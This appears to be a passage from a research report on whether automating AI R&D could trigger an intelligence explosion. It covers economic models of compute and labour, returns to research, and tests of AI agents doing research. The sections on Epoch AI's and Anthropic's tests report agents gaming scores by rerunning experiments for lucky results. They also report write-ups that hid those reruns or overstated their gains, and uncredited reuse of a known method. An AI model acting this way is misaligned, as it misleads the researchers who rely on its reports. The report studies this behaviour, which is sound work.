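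Estimates from manufacturing cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites the sixfold gain that Kokotajlo and Lifland's respondents expected from a company of top researchers. A large part of that expected gain came from choosing better experiments, which has much the same effect as having more compute. Faster thinking should help less because it does not shorten a training run.

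The next objection is that economists usually estimate r from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and forecasters then apply it over several orders of magnitude. The three models in the table differ by only 2% when labour doubles, which supports the objection. But this doesn't imply that the bottleneck is weak, because a formula that fits a narrow range may be too pessimistic or too optimistic outside it.

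Davidson gives less weight to the finding that labour and capital replace each other more easily over long periods. This may happen because businesses reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI workers might reorganise research in days or weeks. They could reorganise planning and coding that quickly, but a new way of doing research may need testing. Davidson also mentions, as a toy example, that unlimited AI workers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. With a fixed number of chips this would be counterproductive, because a language model uses far more arithmetic to multiply two numbers than a chip needs to multiply them directly.

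His least important point is that estimates of r are messy in any industry. That is a reason for wider uncertainty in both directions.

Davidson concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would not hold back an acceleration until its late stages. He says that values within this range make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula's results for r = 0 and r = −0.2 already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown a thousandfold, and by a factor of 16 at 100,000-fold. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

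### What four companies' purchases suggest

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' own data rather than borrow a number from factories. They collected figures for OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Their main regressions use 27 company-year observations, although the periods listed add up to 25.

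If companies minimise their costs, the formula implies

ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, K is research compute and L is the number of staff. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity of 0.7, a company would raise its compute per employee by 62%, while with an elasticity of 2.58 it would raise it sixfold. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant and estimated σ at 2.58. This makes compute and labour strong substitutes, and with equal weights a thousand times the labour would speed up research about 330 times.

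They then tried a version in which research needs near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The number a company can run is K ÷ T, where T is its training compute, multiplied by a constant if smaller tests are informative enough. The equation gains one term:

ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln T

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour, fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

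Suppose, for example, that compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company with a constant staff buys 100 times as much research compute. The first equation gives an elasticity of 2, because a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold increase in compute. Now suppose the company's training runs have also become 100 times larger. Each near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much as before, and the company still runs the same number of them. The second equation gives an elasticity of 0, because the company did not replace any experiments with labour when their price rose tenfold.

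Both equations use the same figures for the companies' purchases. They differ in whether researchers need a certain amount of computation or a certain number of experiments that grow in size with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate. It did, which favours the version based on experiments, though both could be wrong.

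Whitfill and Wu's checks also leave their result for raw compute less secure than their result for near-frontier experiments. The elasticity for raw compute was 2.30 with data from DeepMind alone, 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards (with a margin of error that includes 1), and 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. They describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make the inputs weak complements. It corresponds to r = −0.12, which is inside Davidson's range. For near-frontier experiments, the checks gave elasticity estimates from −0.77 to 0.13.

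### Research compute as a third of training compute

No company publishes figures for its research compute over time, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, and estimated each company's training compute by adding up Epoch AI's figures for its notable models.

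Later spending estimates give a very different ratio. Denain and Wu's figure of 9.6% for final runs implies that OpenAI used more than nine times as much compute for research as for final training in 2024. The $3 billion that the press called training costs evidently paid for much more than final runs.

Getting the ratio wrong by a fixed factor would not affect the estimated elasticity, because the equation's constant would absorb the error. Each company has its own constant, so fixed differences between companies would not matter either. But a ratio that changed over time could bias the estimates. If research compute grew faster than training compute as chips became cheaper, both estimates of the elasticity are probably too low, and if it grew more slowly, they are probably too high.

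The assumption distorts the second equation most. If K is always a third of T, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, even though companies choose that number in the model. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. Once it cancels out, the only thing left to explain is how many people each company employed. The second equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but much of that fit comes from using training compute to predict a third of itself. Whitfill and Wu say in a footnote that this estimate could be badly wrong for that reason.

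Other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include sales and administrative staff. Wage data come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise mostly from job advertisements and salary websites.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other economists, calls their findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. As a cheaper alternative, companies could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help establish the weight a but would be of little use for estimating r, since nobody can distinguish a 41% gain from a 38% gain by intuition.

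### When ideas become harder to find

The constant-elasticity formula gives the pace of research at one moment. To find out whether research keeps accelerating, economists also need to know how progress affects later progress. The usual model, which Charles Jones developed in 1995, can be written as

growth rate of A = constant × Y^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the efficiency of methods, and Y is research effort, which the earlier formula calculates from compute and labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means that people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. For example, a company can remove duplicated text from its training data only once, and then has to look for a less obvious improvement.

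*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies this to a company where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. It treats labour as the only input and sets it equal to compute multiplied by efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and progress accelerates by itself if λ ÷ β, the returns to research, is above 1.

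Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so the returns are 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce raises the growth rate by 52%, but the increased difficulty of finding ideas reduces it by 29%. The net gain is 7%, so the next doubling takes slightly less time than the last. If β were 0.7 instead, each doubling would take longer than the one before, even though AI did all the work.

Researchers usually estimate the returns to research by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compiles several published estimates.

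| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of these ranges include the value 1. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the last two estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the data weak. Counts of papers miss ideas from neighbouring fields, while counts of company staff miss the academics whose work companies use. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that methods improved at a constant rate.

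An even bigger problem is that compute grew throughout the period. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that estimates may therefore count gains that larger experiments made possible as researchers' contributions, especially for methods that help mainly in large models.

### Adding compute to the feedback loop

Whitfill and Wu worked out what happens if research needs both compute and labour, and the company's research compute stays fixed. If the two are substitutes, returns above 1 are still enough for a lasting acceleration. If r = 0, returns must exceed 1 ÷ (1 − a), which is 2 with equal weights. If r is negative, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

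Forecasters often choose r = 0. Examples include METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) and the Forethought report that Davidson was defending.

Counting compute among the inputs also changes the estimated returns. Staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. With equal weights, research inputs grew by

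0.5 × ln 2.4 + 0.5 × ln 3.3 = 1.03

in logarithmic terms. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the returns are ln 3 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.07, well short of the 2 needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites an estimate of tenfold a year that includes later stages of training, and this gives returns of 2.2. The same model therefore predicts either a fading speed-up or a runaway one, depending on which estimate of past efficiency goes into it.

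If r is negative, growth can still accelerate temporarily, until 1% more labour adds too little output to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. With equal weights on labour and computing, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to output at first, and this gain shrinks as labour becomes plentiful. The table shows how much efficiency would improve before growth stopped accelerating if AI supplied all the labour.

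| Returns to research | r = −0.43 | r = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | no acceleration | no acceleration |
| 2.5 | 2.6-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 4 | 13-fold | 243-fold |

Epoch AI said that an elasticity of 0.7 would end a runaway acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson could not tell where the claim came from, since a ceiling on speed doesn't limit how far methods eventually improve. The calculation above supports Epoch AI's claim if the returns are below about 3.7, and every central estimate in the earlier table is below that. Methods would keep improving after the acceleration ended, but at a declining rate.

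These conclusions assume that better methods don't reduce the computing each experiment needs. If they do, and experiments that use less computing remain informative, both inputs grow with efficiency and the condition returns to λ ÷ β > 1, even with a negative r. The argument about near-frontier experiments therefore matters more than the exact value of r.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures AI skill on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimates how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. This approach is meant to avoid choosing a formula for how people, AI and compute combine. By the paper's rough calibration, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reported gains suggest the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, though it appears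 to be rising.

The index rises by about 15 points when effective compute grows tenfold. At 9% a point, that rise multiplies research productivity by about 3.6, which is too little to produce the next tenfold gain in effective compute if returns to research are near 1.

### Automated research with constant compute

Tadepalli's October 2026 model starts from a different objection to the standard model, which assumes that enough extra workers can make up for any lack of skill. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can't yet do at all, and holds the numbers of human researchers and chips constant.

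AI can improve in capability, which increases the share of tasks it can do, or in efficiency, which increases how much work the chips supply on those tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so neither kind of improvement is enough alone.

Suppose 100 people work with chips that supply as much labour as another 1,000 researchers. However many tasks AI can do, the total can't exceed the work of 1,100 researchers. If AI can do only half the tasks, there is another ceiling, at

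100 × (1 − 0.5)^(−1 ÷ (1 − 0.61)) ≈ 590 researchers

however efficient the chips become. At 90% of tasks, this ceiling rises to about 37,000, and the supply of AI labour is the tighter limit.

A lasting acceleration therefore requires two kinds of returns to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07 by dividing annual efficiency growth of 0.92 by annual growth in research staff of 0.86, both in logarithmic terms. The relevant efficiency is that of running a model, because it determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. Most earlier estimates used training efficiency.

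Nobody has a list of all research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. Long tasks are rare enough in METR's set that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. The estimate counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better methods, because the number of chips is fixed. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above 1.

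To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He doesn't treat this share as the probability of a runaway acceleration, since the input ranges came from patchy historical data. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

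The model uses compute only to run AI researchers, not their experiments. Tadepalli calls this a critical omission. If experiments entered with a weight of 0.5 and r = 0, both returns would have to exceed 2 for a draw to pass. The published interval for the efficiency returns, 0.45 to 2.52, suggests that fewer than one draw in ten would pass. The 49% is therefore best read as assuming that experiments are not the bottleneck.

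The model also leaves out some reasons for faster progress. In the model, humans always keep some tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. If AI chose research directions better than any human, the model would treat this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. But exceptionally good choices of experiments might also loosen the limit that the model ignores.

### How many researchers can work at once

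These models also assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some improvements have to wait for the results of others.

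Trammell adds what he calls parallelisation technology, the means of dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's teams of AI agents are an example. Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the number of researchers or the ability to use them together.

If that ability improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard conditions for acceleration still hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

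AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since each new copy can start with the same knowledge and read the others' experimental logs. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. The experiment would have to distinguish the effect of this duplication from the effect of the problem getting harder as the agents use up the easy improvements.

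## Tests of AI agents doing AI research

Economic modellers have to assume how much extra research labour is worth. Testers can measure this on a small scale by fixing a task and its computing budget, then adding cheap labour in the form of an AI agent. In one of the studies below, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. If the agent succeeds, the task probably lacked labour. If it fails with computing to spare, something else is scarce, such as skill in designing experiments.

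In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave human experts and AI agents the same seven research engineering problems on the same machines. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced new solutions more than ten times as fast as the humans, but most were no improvement. The models tested date from 2024 and are far behind today's, but newer agents still tend to make fast early progress and then stall.

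A fixed task can also be used to compare how much different AI assistants help people. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This speed-up is relative to an earlier model on a single task, and the speed-up over working without AI could be larger.

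### Time horizons

METR's researchers introduced the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they estimate how long an expert takes on each task and then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

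chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes 77% of eight-hour tasks and 21% of 100-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people. It doesn't say how long the agent itself works, which may be much less.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, reports that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. Time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

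The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take on them. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. METR has since added longer tasks, but human times remain a weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that if those times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. If the estimate were 27 hours, the true horizon could be 12 or 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although it could change more if METR's testers on the hard tasks were also its most skilled.

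Models do worse when nobody can check the answer quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models also improved on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

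### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whole research projects, from the idea to the final result. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked them for a new way to continue training a model. The new method had to beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

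On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but Sol's method also made training much slower. The share fell to 15% at similar running times and without gains from tricks that Epoch AI disallowed. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. In Owen's longer report of the same title (2026), Fable 5's share is 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A researcher who delegates a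 project to such an agent has to check the result closely, which takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO from their training data. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. So besides knowing which idea works, an agent had to get it working and keep going when early results were bad.

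This was only one task, and Fable 5's score may understate what Anthropic's technology could do, because the company deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two research questions with no single score to improve. The questions came from two papers under review at the NeurIPS conference and not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before.

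Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues preferred these graders to anonymous reviewers, who often disagree with each other. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

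The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machine set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with a bug in the software around the model and other logistics. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

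The agents went wrong after that. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests with artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind would work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called "a huge leap".

The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The experiments needed to be redesigned, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they could have afforded larger tests, but they didn't recognise that they needed them. An outside observer could mistake this for a shortage of computing.

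Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the opposite mistake and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of the money to try different hypotheses and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same faults.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Some team members are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they acknowledge this could have affected the design. But the agent's own reviewer, which saw only the finished papers, never recommended accepting either.

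### Automated researchers on ten measurable failures

An Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported much better results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and invented facts. Public benchmarks already measure all ten.

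For each failure, five agents running Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. A monitor checked the code, and the evaluation rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure.

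The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The contest was unequal because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. They supplied about four ideas per failure, while the agents, working at a steady pace, would have made around 20 attempts in 6.4 hours. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 34% with four attempts and 88% with 20. The agents could therefore have won with ideas no better than the researchers'. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison, and note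 that the best of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards.

The low cost of those attempts still matters. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 that one researcher earned for eight hours. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the results were similar. A human suggestion about where to begin seems to add little when an agent gets a dependable score every half hour.

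In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for a more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% in a behavioural audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

### Why the agents did so much better on one kind of task

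| Test | Starting point | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Small open models as released | Benchmark score after each 30-minute run | Best methods beat every human idea |
| Owen and Bye | A strong existing training method | Benchmark score | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | An open question | Judgement of the original authors | Both papers rejected |

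Having a clear score explains only part of the difference, because Epoch AI's agents had one too. Epoch AI also gave each model about 40 times as much computing time as the Anthropic study used per failure, which was about 75 chip-hours (150 half-hour runs).

The starting points probably matter more. Chen and colleagues' agents only had to improve on small models as released by their developers, and carefully adjusting methods from the literature could achieve a lot. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one known technique, and for power seeking, 95% were versions of another. Epoch AI's agents had to find a new method that beat one people had already refined. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also had to decide what would count as an answer.

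### How far an agent can take an algorithm

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. People can find any of them, while agents can find only a share λ. The share still undiscovered is

remaining = λ × e^(−pH − qA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−pH)

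where H and A are spending on people and on agents, and p and q are the rates at which they find improvements within their reach. Agent spending appears only in the first term, so it can never remove the second.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the improvements and find them five times as fast as people for the same money. Let p be 1 and q be 5, with spending measured in months of a researcher's salary. The company should begin with agents, and switch to people when the next dollar buys equal progress from either. That happens at

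A = (1 ÷ q) × ln[λ(q − p) ÷ ((1 − λ)p)] = 0.36

By then the agents have found half of all the improvements. Spending another 0.36 months' salary on agents would lower the share of improvements still undiscovered only from 50% to 42%, while spending it on people would lower it to 35%. If an agent and a person each started from the beginning with equal budgets, the person would overtake the agent after about 0.9 months' salary. Cunningham and Shetty use this crossing point as a measure of an agent's ability, a kind of time horizon, although it depends on how much work people and earlier agents have done on the algorithm.

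They give two separate estimates for agents in March 2026, about a week of professional work and about a month, and call the evidence for the second very loose. Either way, running the agent twice doesn't produce twice the progress, because the second run mostly finds improvements the first already found. A more capable agent can find further improvements, so their model predicts a jump in progress with each new generation and slower gains in between. The process would sustain itself if each doubling of agents' time horizon helped produce more than one further doubling in the next generation.

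Cunningham and Shetty's model would explain the contrast between the Anthropic and Epoch AI tests if many easy improvements to the small AI models remained, while people had already found most of those in the other test. But in their model, progress depends only on thinking, and they acknowledge that it leaves out the scarce computing needed for experiments. They suspect that pretraining is especially hard for agents to improve because testing a change to it takes so long.

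### Whether the agents' ideas hold up

AI agents have found many small improvements that work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, let an agent change the training program of a small language model for about two days. Each test took around five minutes on one chip. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy says the changes it kept were all real improvements and that their gains add up.

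That is a success rate of about 3%, lower than the 10% assumed for the hypothetical company in earlier sections. The lower rate hardly matters when tests are this cheap. The 700 runs used about 58 chip-hours, which at $2 an hour is less than $6 for each change kept. However, some of the changes that worked were new random seeds, which can improve a result by luck without improving the method. The agent may have kept other changes because of luck too.

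Google has put AI-designed improvements to use. It reports that its AlphaEvolve system made an important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster and, by scheduling jobs better, recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

In the public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, two AI contributions cut the training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, mostly through more efficient code. The optimizer Muon, a human idea from the contest, cut it by 21%. Muon's advantage shrank when Wen, Hall and colleagues retested it on larger models, so for both human and AI ideas, an early result from the contest is weak evidence about large-scale training.

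Such examples can't establish how often AI proposals succeed, because people mostly publicise the successes. METR (2026) makes the same point about reports of AI contributions in general. The Anthropic study is more informative because it counted every attempt. It identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a high score, much as the models in Epoch AI's test did. A hidden benchmark or fresh repeats would expose most such gains, but the repeats use computing time that could have tested something else.

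### Coding, experiment design and choice of problem

The case for automation is strongest in coding. Agents can now build and run small experiments with little help, so a shortage of programmers should no longer hold up many projects of that size. But some models failed to reproduce SDPO, which shows the limits of this automation. One of them, Fable 5.1, had to determine whether its bad results came from the method or from its own implementation. People also find this one of the hardest parts of research.

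Experiment design depends heavily on the feedback an agent gets. An agent that can run a test every half hour can make up for a poor choice by trying again. In the NeurIPS experiment, the agents had to judge how large a test needed to be to settle a question, and often judged badly. More agents of the same kind would probably have run more small, inconclusive tests.

The tests offer little evidence about how well AI agents choose research problems, because people chose almost all of the problems. In the Anthropic study, researchers had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect generating and prioritising ideas. Epoch AI has begun to test models on such work, using its own staff's tasks, which include planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in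 *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of its criteria on average. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even these newer models didn't meet the standard expected of an employee. Baig and colleagues found that models are also poor at choosing between research proposals.

Agents could still speed up research a lot, since people can choose the problems and leave much of the remaining work to them. METR found that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026, two months after Kirgis and colleagues published their rejections.

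### Shared machines, long runs and months of work

The agents in these tests had reserved computing time. At a company, an agent's experiments would compete with everyone else's, so 700 small experiments could delay a colleague's more important run. The agent described in the first section, which spent ten weeks on model designs, did have to share its cluster.

The tests also involve much shorter runs than frontier research does. An agent that gets a result every 30 minutes can complete 48 rounds in a day. If each result takes 23 days, as in the earlier example of a training run, the agent can't rely on trial and error. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, and suggest training models to predict which experiments deserve a long run.

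Even a 27-hour time horizon covers only three or four working days, while the NeurIPS papers took months. Over months, a researcher also has to notice if the original question was a poor one or if another team has answered it.

OpenRSI, an early-stage project with university partners, plans larger tests that give agents real model-development tasks. One task in pretraining uses 18,432 H100 chip-hours per run, and one in later training uses 20,864. Each task's total is several times what Epoch AI provided, but less than 2% of the 1.1 million chip-hours in the 23-day run.

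## Evidence from inside AI companies in 2026

The agents in those tests had machines to themselves and worked on one problem for a few days. Finding out whether AI speeds up a whole company's research requires examining the company's own records. METR published such an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Later that month, OpenAI released a record of how well its models from GPT-3.5 onward predict text.

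### What METR saw at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of the data, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

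Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement about the questions that matter most here. Publishing everything might not have settled those questions, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

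METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### How much faster the models improved

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times the old rate.

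The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of question difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

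When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

Anthropic had previously published an estimate of about 1.7, which newer, unreleased models raised to 1.9. These models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with the large model Mythos, and then continued at its old pace, though Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue this. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. If so, part of the gain came from a single jump that may not happen again.

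Another online commentator, nostalgebraist, suspects that the acceleration has little to do with AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the commentator notes that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. METR partly agrees, and thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

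### What METR concluded about causes and bottlenecks

METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Another researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that people tried far more ideas with AI. If so, research labour had been limiting the number of experiments. The AI systems mostly assisted people. METR found that the systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

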